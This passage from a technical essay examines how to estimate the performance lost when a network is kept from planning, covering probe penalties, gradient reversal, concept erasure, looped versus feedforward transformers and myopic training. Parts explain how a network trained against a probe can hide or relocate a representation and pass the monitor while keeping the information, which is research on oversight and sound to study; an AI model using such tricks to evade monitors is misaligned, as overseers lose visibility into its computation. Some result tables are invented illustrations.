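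In Sokoban, a penalty on the probe's scores for future pushes could fail in the same way. The network could shift its activations on every square toward "never" and keep a plan that a new probe could easily read. Maximizing the frozen probe's error could also fail, because the network could make the probe predict "left" whenever the agent will push right, and such consistent errors carry as much information about the plan as correct predictions.

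A fixed probe also detects plans only in the combinations of activations it was trained to read. A network trained from different random weights won't necessarily store its plan in the same combinations, so this method is suitable only for fine-tuning an existing planner.

Wehner and Fritz also used the probe to score replies. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and they trained it to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity score. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to about 15%, yet new probes still had AUCs of at least 0.926. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped representing toxic content or only stopped writing it. The same ambiguity would arise in an experiment on planning that rewarded the agent for games a probe scored as unplanned.

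### Retraining the probe alongside the network

In *gradient reversal*, the probe keeps learning during training. Each update changes the probe's weights to lower its loss $\ell$, and changes the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the task loss but raise $\ell$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

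where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the network moves its plan to another combination of activations, the probe can follow. Making the probe reliably wrong no longer works for long, since the probe will learn to reverse its answers.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested how much information this method leaves behind. They trained a small recurrent network to classify the sentiment of tweets while training a probe to predict the author's race. The dataset's race labels were inferred from language and location. The two groups were equally large, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

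| | Sentiment accuracy | Race accuracy, new probe |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Gradient reversal | 64.7% | 56.0% |

A new probe with the same architecture and training data as the one used in training still did better than chance. On tweets that the network had not seen in training, a new probe reached 59.7%. The original probe was at 49.0%, which on its own suggests that the look-ahead representations were completely removed. It may have done worse partly because a probe that trains alongside a changing network is always slightly out of date.

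Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the penalty. Raising its weight $\lambda$ from the standard value of 1 to between 1.5 and 3 left more information about race in the network, and at 5 the network predicted sentiment no better than chance. Larger probes didn't help on this task. Training against five probes at once lowered a new probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn its main task. More generally, a network trained against a monitor can learn to pass its checks while retaining what the monitor is meant to detect, so the final check needs fresh probes and positive controls.

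### Erasing the information

Concept erasure deletes information directly from the activations. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). They train a linear probe, remove the directions in activation space that it uses, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe does better than guessing. They used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

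*LEACE* (2023) does the linear part in one step. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every label:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid z=i]=\mathbb{E}[h]\quad\text{for every label } i.$$

The smallest edit that achieves this, in terms of mean squared change, is

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW\big(h-\mathbb{E}[h]\big).$$

$W$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ selects the directions in which the averages for the labels differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With the five labels for box pushes (up, down, left, right and never), the edit removes at most four of the 32 dimensions at each square. A probe that reads several squares together may still recover the labels unless the experimenter fits the eraser on all of those squares together.

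Activations can also have the same average for every plan and still fully determine the plan. Suppose two activations $u$ and $v$ are each 1 or −1 equally often, and the agent will push left whenever $uv=1$ and right whenever $uv=-1$. Both activations then average zero before left pushes and before right pushes, so a linear probe can only guess and LEACE changes nothing. But a network can recover the plan exactly by multiplying $u$ by $v$. The DRC agent's layers contain multiplications of this kind.

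To use erasure during training, an experimenter would refit the eraser regularly and apply it in every forward pass. *LEACE* proposes training under such constraints as future work, and leaves open whether gradient descent would get around them with nonlinear codes. This version has no $\lambda$, but the experimenter can vary how many dimensions to erase. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) varies this number with an eraser for nonlinear information, and finds that the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remain.

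### A training run in Sokoban

An experimenter training a DRC agent from scratch with gradient reversal would naturally attach the probe to each layer's memory, where Bush and colleagues found the plan. They read the memory only after the last of the three runs through the layers. The penalty, however, has to cover both the memory and the output of every layer on every run, or the agent could keep a plan in the part left out.

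For each square, the probe predicts the same two directions as in their study. The experimenter has to store whole games, label them after they end and then compute the penalty. The games should be recent, because the agent's plans change as it learns. The probe's loss should give the five labels equal weight, as the macro F1 score does.

The probe, and therefore the penalty, should cover only steps after the agent's next action. Any agent, planning or not, has to represent its next action somewhere in order to take it.

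The experimenter trains several agents at each value of $\lambda$, freezes them and trains new probes. The results could look like this invented example, in which decodability is the macro F1 score for box pushes:

| $\lambda$ | Levels solved | Decodability, training probe | Decodability, new probe | Does the independent check find planning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.93 | 0.93 | yes |
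| 0.1 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.85 | yes |
| 1 | 87% | 0.28 | 0.60 | yes |
| 3 | 82% | 0.25 | 0.30 | no |
| 10 | 71% | 0.25 | 0.27 | no |
| 30 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |

Suppose also that a new probe scores 0.30 on an agent with too few layers to plan. This score comes from heuristic features of the position, so an agent that does not plan should score 0.30.

### How to read the curve

The curve plots levels solved against decodability for the new probe. It starts flat because the agent can lose some information about its future steps without solving fewer levels. The solve rate then falls by 8 points as decodability drops to 0.30, and by another 11 points while decodability hardly changes. The second drop doesn't reflect lost planning, because the penalty is now removing features that even a non-planning agent has.

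The estimated capability loss is therefore 8 points, based on the best agent that passes the check. Using the last row would give 70 points, which is too high because that agent is a bad example of a planning-free network. Relying on the training probe would lead to an underestimate of 3 points, since that probe is already below 0.30 at $\lambda=1$, where the agent still plans.

If no agent passed the check, the curve would have no point at which to measure the capability loss. Extrapolating to lower decodability wouldn't help, since the agent might switch abruptly from planning to heuristics. Even if an agent passes, the measurement could still be off by as much as the check's detection limit allows. Picking the best of many passing agents also favors those that passed by mistake, so the experimenter should run the chosen agent on the tests that were set aside.

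The 8-point figure may also be too high. The penalty discourages every representation of future steps, including look-ahead without evaluation, which a network that doesn't plan may still use. Better methods may lose less performance for the same reduction in decodability. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) traces curves of this trade-off by erasing information gradually while guarding against nonlinear probes. Its curves are better than those of earlier methods, and they improve further for more capable models whose representations keep different properties more separate. A curve from one method therefore shows the performance lost with that method, and the unavoidable loss may be smaller.

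The horizontal axis should be decodability rather than the penalty weight $\lambda$, because a larger $\lambda$ doesn't reliably remove more of the penalized representation. With one version of Wehner and Fritz's penalty, 37%, 36%, 32% and 34% of replies were toxic at $\lambda$ = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, compared with 40% without a penalty.

### Good moves that give away the future

The best current move is often a good predictor of later moves, so an agent that finds it by heuristics can appear to represent future moves. Excluding the next action from the probe's labels doesn't solve this problem.

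In a set of positions, the best push might be right half the time and up the other half. After pushing right, the agent might later push a second box left in 90% of cases, but in only 10% after pushing up. A probe that reads only the present push could then predict with 90% accuracy whether the agent will push the second box left. The penalty would therefore make it harder for the agent to represent its present push, even though this involves no look-ahead.

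He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that complete erasure can't avoid this conflict. Let $s$ be a score, computed linearly from the activations, whose average is higher by $d$ when the best push is right. Let $\beta$ be the difference in how often "right" is best between positions with and without the later push to the left. Here $\beta=0.9-0.1=0.8$. If the score contains no information about the later push beyond what the present push implies, its average differs between the two kinds of position by

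$$\beta d=0.8\,d.$$

Linear erasure requires this difference to be zero. Either $d$ becomes zero, so the score no longer distinguishes the two pushes, or the score must vary with the later push among positions that share the same best push. So a network that satisfies the constraint and still represents its best move linearly must contain additional information about the future. He and colleagues prove a similar result for erasure that also defeats nonlinear probes.

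One demonstration of the problem uses about 19,000 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of about 0.89. After erasure with LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker using the erased data scored below 0.89, which looks like success.

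Their solution is to erase the property separately for each value of the task label. This recovered most of the task performance that LEACE had lost when a linear classifier made the diagnosis. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2020, training each of their probes on examples from a single task class. In Sokoban, the equivalent is to penalize only what the activations add to a prediction from the present action $a$:

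$$D_a=\ell(z\mid a)-\ell(z\mid a,h),$$

where each $\ell$ is the loss of a probe with access to the listed information. The experimenter can also give both probes simple features of the board, such as whether a box is next to a free target, so that the agent pays no penalty for representing these. But the more the probes get, the more of a real plan the penalty will miss, because part of the plan will be predictable from those features. The independent check is still necessary.

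### Comparing with random directions

Erasure needs the same kind of control as deleting a circuit. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared removing the directions that encode a property with removing the same number of random directions. They applied INLP to the final-layer activations of the language model BERT and measured how often it still identified the word at each position. The words were visible in the input, so the intact model was right about 94% of the time.

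| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine word classes | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse word classes | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In the first row, removing random directions did almost as much damage as removing the property, as we might expect when so few of BERT's 768 dimensions remain. The result for coarse word classes is more convincing, because removing them did about 28 points more damage than removing random directions. A probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did no harm. The model represented it but didn't need it at that stage. The same could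 be true of some information about future moves in Sokoban.

Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and trained its output layer to use them. For coarse word classes, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the removal had destroyed little else that mattered. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the removal had also destroyed other useful information. An experimenter could similarly give a penalized Sokoban agent the plan of an unrestricted agent and see whether it solves as many levels as before. Full recovery wouldn't rule out all such damage, because correct labels can help an undamaged network too, and they raised the intact BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

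The size of the loss also depends on the erasure method. When *LEACE* repeated the test of word classes on BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17. In a separate test on the language model LLaMA 7B, using LEACE to remove word classes from the input to every layer raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older linear method raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. Both methods therefore had a much larger effect than removing random directions, but the older one did much more damage unrelated to word classes.

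Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) explain how such damage can arise in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A linear probe trained to separate two labels by the widest possible margin will use any feature that helps with the hardest cases, even if features of the property itself are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing what the probe reads then damages those other features too. When they applied INLP to a classifier that didn't use the property at all, the classifier either lost accuracy or began to use the property. They show that gradient reversal can fail for related reasons. Random directions are a poor control for this problem because they rarely line up with the other features the probe uses.

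### Control penalties

Penalizing random directions is even less useful as a control when the penalty applies throughout training, because the network can learn to store the same information in other directions. The experimenter needs to use, as controls, other penalties that are about as hard to satisfy as the one on look-ahead.

One control should penalize a feature that is as decodable as future pushes but unrelated to them. The experimenter could paint random marks on the floor of each level, using five colors with the same frequencies as the five push labels. The marks don't affect the game, so an agent loses nothing by forgetting them, and any drop in its solve rate comes from training against a probe. If the marks turn out to be less decodable than the agent's plan, the experimenter could instead penalize the direction in which the agent last pushed a box off each square. This feature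 has the same five labels but refers to the past. The experimenter would have to make sure that past pushes don't predict future ones, which they may do when a box travels in a straight line.

Another control should penalize features of the present position, such as the directions in which the agent could currently push a box off each square. A good agent needs this information whether it plans or not. This control measures how much performance the agent loses when training suppresses useful information about the board. All of these penalties should lower the decodability of their targets by the same amount, which may require different values of $\lambda$.

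Suppose the solve rate falls by 8 points with the look-ahead penalty, by 1 with the penalty on floor marks and by 12 with the penalty on possible pushes. The 1-point drop suggests that training against a probe does little harm by itself. To interpret the 12-point drop, the experimenter has to test how well new probes can read possible pushes from the agent trained with the look-ahead penalty. If the probes work as well on this agent as on an unrestricted one, losing information about possible pushes can't explain the 8-point drop. If they work much less well, that loss might explain all of it.

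The experimenter can also apply the look-ahead penalty to the agent that has too few layers to plan. That agent has no planning to lose, so a lower solve rate must come from unintended damage to other abilities or from poor tuning. It also helps to report separately the performance that the intervention should leave intact. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) does this with artificial data in which one part of the target depends on the erased concept and two parts don't. In Sokoban, the experimenter can report the solve rate on reflex levels, which need only one clear push.

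## What can comparisons of feedforward and recurrent networks at matched compute show?

An experimenter can choose an architecture that should make planning harder to learn, instead of deleting a planning circuit or penalizing its representations. The usual comparison is between a *feedforward* network, which passes information through each layer once, and a *recurrent* network, which applies some of its layers repeatedly. Feedforward networks can also plan, so the difference between the two networks' scores at equal compute does not isolate the value of planning. There are also several reasonable ways to equalize compute, and studies from 2026 disagree about which kind of language model is better, largely because they hold different quantities fixed.

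### Why might recurrence help a network plan?

Many planning methods apply one operation repeatedly. In Sokoban, the DRC agent runs nine layers before an action but stores only three sets of weights. Each layer can add up to two squares to a route, for a maximum of 18. A feedforward network must learn the operation separately in each layer that needs it.

A recurrent network can also run for more steps on a harder problem, while a feedforward network always runs the same number of layers. For example, waiting five time steps gives the DRC agent another 45 layers of computation.

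Extra runs help only up to a point. The DRC agent's gain levels off after about six waiting steps. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers with varying numbers of loops and found that each further loop at test time brings a smaller improvement. Schwethelm and colleagues, who reviewed this result, report that the improvement stops at about the average number of loops used in training.

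The DRC agent combines two kinds of recurrence. *Recurrence over time* carries memory from one action to the next, so the agent can continue a plan it began earlier. *Recurrence over depth* repeats layers before a single action, so the agent can build a longer plan. A looped transformer adds only recurrence over depth.

Ordinary transformers have no loops, but they can reuse what they computed for earlier words. However, a result from layer 10 can reach only layer 11 and above unless the model writes it as text and reads it again. Comparing the DRC agent with a feedforward agent therefore removes both kinds of recurrence at once, while comparing looped and ordinary transformers changes only whether layers share weights.

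### Feedforward networks can plan

Leela's network looks ahead within one forward pass even though it has no loops, and Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a feedforward Sokoban agent. A looped transformer is almost a special case of an ordinary transformer that runs the same number of layers. The ordinary model can therefore represent almost any planner that a looped model of the same width can learn, although gradient descent may be less likely to find that planner.

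Depth limits how much a feedforward network can plan in one pass. If a network can add at most two squares to a route per layer, a 24-layer network can't build a 60-square route in one pass. It could still plan part of the route, or learn to join longer pieces. A very shallow network is therefore useful as a control that cannot plan, but the absence of loops alone is weak evidence that a network doesn't plan. Recurrent networks don't all plan either, since a network may use the extra iterations to improve its heuristics.

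### What does "matched compute" leave free?

Let $d$ be the width of a transformer, meaning how many numbers represent each token. Let $L_s$ be the number of layers it stores, $L_r$ the number it runs per token and $D$ the number of tokens in its training text. A layer has about $12d^2$ weights. Each weight takes about two operations per token when the model runs and six when it trains, so

$$N\approx 12d^2L_s,\qquad F\approx 24d^2L_r,\qquad C\approx 72d^2L_rD,$$

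where $N$ is the number of parameters, $F$ the operations per token at inference and $C$ the operations for the whole of training. These formulas leave out the embeddings and the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{F}{N}\approx 2\,\frac{L_r}{L_s}.$$

The ratio of operations per token to parameters is 2 for an ordinary transformer and higher for a looped one, regardless of width. So if every token uses every weight, a looped model can match an ordinary one in parameters or in operations per token, but not both.

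Schwethelm and colleagues show how much the two rules differ. The models below all have a width of 2,176. The last column gives the memory each model needs to store its activations for a text of about 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Parameters | Operations per token | Memory per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 20 | 1,136 million | 3.1 billion | 0.71 GB |
| Eight loops, same layers run | 6 | 20 | 350 million | 3.3 billion | 0.71 GB |
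| Eight loops, same parameters | 20 | 132 | 1,146 million | 20.0 billion | 4.71 GB |

The third model needs so much memory that an 80 GB processor can handle only 16 such texts at once, compared with 105 for the ordinary model. The experimenter could reduce its training compute by giving it less text, but then the models would have been trained on different text, and the looped one would still take more compute to run.

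*Mixture-of-experts* models partly solve this problem. Their layers contain many alternative subnetworks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experimenter can therefore add experts to a looped model to replace lost parameters while adding few operations. But the looped model then differs from the model it is compared with in its number of experts, and usually in its width.

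Capability cost is defined for a given compute budget, so an experiment on planning fits the definition most closely if it matches the networks' operations in both training and inference and lets their parameter counts vary. A developer limited mainly by memory would need a comparison that uses a different matching rule.

### How much is a loop worth?

Schwethelm and colleagues used this rule in the most systematic of these comparisons. Every model in their main experiment runs 20 layers per token. In the looped models, the first two and last two layers are unshared, and repeated passes through a shared block make up the other 16. They trained 116 models with one (an ordinary transformer), two, four or eight loops, using six training budgets from $4.64\times10^{17}$ to $2.15\times10^{19}$ operations and several widths at each budget.

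They then fitted one formula to the losses of all 116 models:

$$L=E+A\,\big(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}\big)^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters in layers that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the shared block, and $r$ is the number of loops. The expression in parentheses is the model's *effective size*, the number of parameters an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on the same amount of text. Running the shared block again would help as much as adding a new block if the exponent $\varphi$ were 1, and would not help at all if it were 0.

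The fitted exponent is 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53, so running a block four times is about equivalent to having $4^{0.46}\approx1.9$ separate blocks. In the table, the extra loss is the best looped model's loss minus the best ordinary model's loss at the same training budget.

| Loops | Layers in the shared block | Parameters, compared with an ordinary model of the same width | Separate blocks that the loops are worth | Extra loss in nats |
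|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 1.4 | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 1.9 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 2.6 | 0.09–0.12 |

The gaps were wider at small budgets and hardly changed between the two largest. To see whether the gap persists, the researchers trained one ordinary model and one with four loops at about 20 times the largest of these budgets. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, within the range for the smaller models. The exponent also stayed at about 0.47 when they added models that run 18 or 24 layers.

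Their claim that a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million comes from counting layers. In an ordinary 20-layer model with a billion parameters, each layer has 50 million. The version with four loops stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers, or 400 million parameters, plus about 8 million in a small extra layer that feeds early activations back in before each loop. Its effective size is

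$$\big(4+4^{0.46}\times4\big)\times50\text{ million}\approx580\text{ million}.$$

It still runs 20 layers per token, so it takes as much compute to train as the ordinary model with a billion parameters. The 410 million figure includes the small extra layer, but the 580 million figure doesn't. Including it would raise the 580 million to about 594 million.

The exponent applies to one way of training looped models. A variant called *truncated backpropagation* computes gradients through only the last half of the loops. This saves about 30% of the training operations per token, so the models could train on more text with the same compute. The extra text lowered their loss, but each loop became less useful, with the exponent falling from 0.45 to 0.38 when fitted to the four smallest budgets. Hyperconnections, the parallel channels between loops, also lowered the loss but raised the exponent to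 0.65. A drop in a recurrent network's loss therefore does not by itself show that its recurrence has become more valuable.

A power of $r$ also grows without limit, and the benefit of looping may not. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, propose an effective size that levels off:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N+\kappa_1N_{\text{rec}}\big(1-e^{-(r-1)/\kappa_2}\big).$$

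Here $\kappa_1$ sets the largest possible gain and $\kappa_2$ sets how quickly the model approaches it. They fitted this curve and the power law to models with up to eight loops, then predicted losses at 16 loops. The typical error was 0.009 nats for their curve and 0.031 nats for the power law, which predicted losses that were too low. The gains also leveled off in mixture-of-experts models, but later, perhaps because a token can pass through different experts on each loop.

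### Why do other studies favor looping?

Four studies from 2026, each of which held something different fixed, report that looped language models match or beat ordinary ones, at least on some tasks. Besides the studies by Prairie and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, these are *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *SMELT* (2026).

| Study | Held equal | How the looped model differed | Result for the looped model |
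|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie and colleagues | Parameters, training text | More operations | Up to 2.99 points higher on a set of benchmarks |
| Gao and colleagues | Time per training step, training text | A third fewer parameters, more operations | Higher benchmark average after about 600 billion tokens |
| *SMELT* | Operations per token, parameters, memory, training text (all but the text approximately) | More layers run, narrower, more experts | Same loss with 7–18% less training compute |
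| Chen and colleagues | Training operations | Under half the parameters, half the text, more operations at inference | About equal on reasoning, worse on knowledge |

The first result shows that additional computation helps a model of fixed size. It doesn't show that loops use that computation better than new layers would, because the ordinary model never got the extra operations. In a separate analysis, Prairie and colleagues fixed both the number of parameters and the training compute, and found that loops and training text should increase together as the available compute grows. This is evidence for using some of the training compute on loops when memory is scarce, although the resulting model also needs more compute to run.

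The same study shows how easily poor tuning can disadvantage a recurrent network. A standard looped model failed to train at four of the five learning rates the researchers tried. Their redesigned version, which limits how strongly each loop carries over the previous state, trained at all five. An experimenter who copied the learning rate from a feedforward network could mistake such a failure for a weakness of recurrence.

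Gao and colleagues matched training time on real hardware instead of operations. They compared a looped mixture-of-experts model that stores 20 billion parameters with an ordinary one that stores 30 billion. The looped model stores fewer layers, so training it takes less memory. Each processor can therefore handle twice as many examples at once and work more efficiently. They used the time saved to make the looped model larger. A training step then took about as long for both models, but the looped one did roughly 1.42 times as many operations in its main layers. It was behind for the first 600 billion of 800 billion training tokens. They report similar efficiency gains on several kinds of processor, but matching on time still doesn't separate the effect of recurrence from the effects of hardware and software.

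The closest match is in *SMELT*, which runs the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice. In one pair, the ordinary model runs 12 layers and the looped one runs 18. The looped model is narrower to offset the extra operations, with a width of 1,056 instead of 1,280, and has 288 experts per layer instead of 192 to regain the lost parameters. It uses 2.9% more operations per token and has 0.4% more parameters. In models of up to 54 billion parameters, looping's estimated saving in training compute grew from 7–10% at $10^{20}$ operations to 15–18% at $10^{21}$.

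These looped models run more layers, so depth alone could explain their advantage. *SMELT* tests this at one model size by giving an ordinary model 18 layers too, with about the same number of operations and parameters. Its loss was 1.954 nats, compared with 1.945 for the 12-layer ordinary model and 1.926 for the looped one. The extra layers made the ordinary model slightly worse, so sharing weights must have helped in some other way, although each figure comes from a single training run. Three or four loops did worse than two, since the model had to become narrower still.

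This seems to contradict the losses that Schwethelm and colleagues found, but their looped models lost 39% to 69% of their parameters, with no experts added to replace those parameters. Both results make sense if looping helps modestly but losing that many parameters hurts more. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their fitted law. At a budget of $5\times10^{21}$ operations, it predicts that the best model that fits in 3 GB has two loops and the best that fits in 10 GB has none, so the memory limit alone can determine whether recurrence is worthwhile.

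### Knowledge and reasoning

The comparison by Chen and colleagues shows most clearly what looped models are good at. Their ordinary model has 2.9 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens, while their looped model has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 3 trillion. Both used the same number of training operations. Running the looped model with four loops takes 1.5 times as many operations per token as running the ordinary one. Scores are percentages.

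| Test | Ordinary model | Looped model, four loops | Same looped model, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.6 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 42.9 | 41.5 | 10.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 39.8 | 27.1 | 18.2 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 13.8 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.9 | 42.2 | 29.2 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.2 | 46.7 | 36.6 |

The looped model matches a model about twice its size on reasoning but does much worse on factual knowledge. It has fewer parameters and was trained on half as much text, either of which could explain the missing knowledge. In *SMELT*, where parameters and training text are equal, the largest looped model did slightly better than the ordinary one on world knowledge too. That gain was about what its lower loss would predict, but on symbolic problems it did 1.9 percentage points better than predicted. These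 results suggest that looped models lose knowledge mainly when they have fewer parameters or less training text, and that repeated computation helps more with reasoning.

An earlier study by Saunshi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. According to *SMELT*'s summary, looped models predicted text less well than ordinary models with the same number of operations, but improved disproportionately on reasoning.

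Schwethelm and colleagues did not find this advantage, but their models were small, trained with less than a hundredth of the compute that Chen and colleagues used, and may have been too weak at reasoning tasks to show it. They also found a smaller penalty for factual knowledge, with an exponent of 0.58 instead of 0.46, which goes against the idea that looped models mainly lose facts.

The last column in the table instead measures how much the looped model relies on recurrence. Running the model only once cut its GSM8K score from 41.5 to 10.5, because its weights were trained to work over several loops. A model of the same size trained without loops might do much better.

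An advantage in reasoning isn't evidence of planning either. *SMELT* examined the second loop in a bracket-matching task with worked examples in the prompt. On the first loop, the most important attention head put 60% of its attention on the start of the text, where models often place unneeded attention, and 24% on the answers in the examples. On the second loop, the figures were 2% and 85%. The second loop helped this head find relevant text, but there was no sign that it represented future steps. None of these scaling studies report a test for internal planning.

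### The DRC agent against feedforward agents

Guez and colleagues made the comparison that comes closest to testing planning in 2019, when they trained their new DRC agent and several others on Sokoban, all with model-free reinforcement learning. Two of the other agents were feedforward. One was a plain convolutional network, and the other was a deeper residual network, in which each block adds its output to the previous block's output. Another agent was recurrent like the DRC agent but stored its memory as a flat list of numbers instead of a grid. Others had a structure designed for planning, such as a network that simulates the results of its actions with a learned model.

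The DRC agent learned much faster than the feedforward agents and eventually solved nearly all of the unfiltered test levels. The residual network came within a few percentage points of it by the end of training. The agents with a built-in planning structure did worse than the DRC agent, and the recurrent agent with flat memory did worse than both the DRC agent and the feedforward networks. Recurrence alone was therefore not enough to outperform the feedforward networks, and much of the DRC agent's advantage may come from a memory laid out like the board.

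We can't use the result to measure how much planning helps, though it was reasonable at the time to see it as evidence that recurrence lets an agent learn to plan. The residual network may have planned too, as later evidence from a feedforward Sokoban agent suggests. If so, the final gap of a few points is between two agents that both plan. The agents also differed in depth, memory and number of parameters, so we can't say which difference mattered. Good agents solve almost all of the unfiltered levels, so any gap between them on those levels must be small.

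### Crossing architecture with planning

A comparison of architectures estimates the value of recurrence under one matching rule. To measure the value of planning, the experimenter needs four kinds of agent: recurrent and feedforward, each in an unrestricted version and a version that passes the full check for being planning-free. All four should have the same budget under the same rule. The results might look like this invented example, in percentages of Sokoban levels solved:

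| | Unrestricted | Planning-free | Loss without planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Feedforward | 86% | 78% | 8 points |
| Advantage of recurrence | 6 points | 2 points | |

An ordinary architecture comparison includes only the unrestricted agents, for which recurrence adds 6 points. Recurrence still adds 2 points for agents that don't plan, perhaps because repeated layers help their heuristics combine information from distant parts of the board. The other 4 points depend on planning. The capability lost without planning is 12 points, the difference between the best unrestricted agent and the best planning-free agent of either architecture.

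Comparing the two unrestricted agents can also fail to show the value of planning at all. If both planned equally well and solved 90% of levels, the gap between them would be zero, even if neither could solve more than 70% without planning.

The experimenter has to create the planning-free agents with an intervention, such as a penalty during training or a deletion followed by retraining. If the experimenter instead trained many agents and compared those that plan with those that don't, the agents that failed to learn planning might score lower partly because poor tuning made them train badly in general.

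The same intervention may do different amounts of collateral damage in the two architectures. In a recurrent agent, a penalty on one pass through the layers changes weights that every other pass uses. Each architecture therefore needs its own control penalties. Each also needs its own detection limit, because some tests for planning, such as giving the agent extra thinking time, work only on agents with memory. If planning is harder to detect in feedforward agents, more residual planning will go unnoticed there, and the loss from removing planning will look smaller than it is.

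The experimenter can separate the two kinds of recurrence by training another DRC agent from scratch, with its memory reset before every action. This agent still runs its layers three times per action, but it has to make a new plan each time. Unlike the agent in the deletion experiment, which was already trained, it can learn to do without stored plans, so its score gives a better estimate of how much recurrence over time helps.

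The experimenter should also sort the results by the length of each level's shortest solution. If recurrence helps by allowing longer plans, its advantage among unrestricted agents should grow on levels whose routes are too long for the feedforward agent's layers, and should grow much less among planning-free agents. If the advantage grows equally in both groups, the extra runs are probably helping with something other than planning.

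## What do myopic training objectives measure?

The last of the four designs keeps the architecture and changes the training objective. *Myopic training* does not reward computation for being useful at later steps, so the network might never learn to plan. The resulting drop in performance might then show how much planning helps. In the experiments so far, however, myopic training has also blocked useful computation unrelated to planning, and it still allows some forms of planning.

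### How a later token trains an earlier one

A transformer language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. The model uses this state to compute a *key*, which helps determine how much later positions attend to the token, and a *value*, which is the information they receive from it. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that each hidden state therefore both helps predict the next token and supplies keys and values to every later position.

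Training improves the computation at each token both for predicting the next token and for helping with later predictions. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and has to predict "Paris". At the word "is", it attends to "France", so its loss depends on the hidden states there. The gradient passes back through this connection, and the weights change so that the computation at "France" would have been more helpful for predicting "Paris".

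Let $\ell_j$ be the loss of the prediction made at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, but labelling them by position separates two training signals:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The first sum trains each position to make its own prediction. Myopic training leaves out the second sum, which trains each position to help with later predictions.

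*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) removes the second sum with a *stop-gradient*, which passes numbers forward unchanged but blocks gradients. It is applied to the hidden states of earlier tokens before keys and values are computed from them. The model can still use the information stored at "France", and it still learns which information to retrieve from there. But the loss on "Paris" no longer trains the computation at "France" to be useful later.

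This comparison avoids two problems of the other designs. The myopic and ordinary models have the same architecture and use the same compute at inference, so researchers don't need a rule for matching them. Both models can also learn from scratch, so the myopic model can develop heuristics during training, unlike a network that has just lost its planning circuit.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

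Information from an earlier position can be useful later for two reasons. In *pre-caching*, the model computes features because they will help with a later prediction, even though they don't help with the present one. *Breadcrumbs* are features the model computes for the present prediction that also happen to be useful later. For example, a model may encode that France is a country because this helps predict the next word, and the same information then helps it predict "Paris".

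To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues first define a myopic model. Let $\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$ be the loss at position $i$ if the model uses the weights $\tilde\theta$ at all earlier positions and $\theta$ at position $i$. The weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

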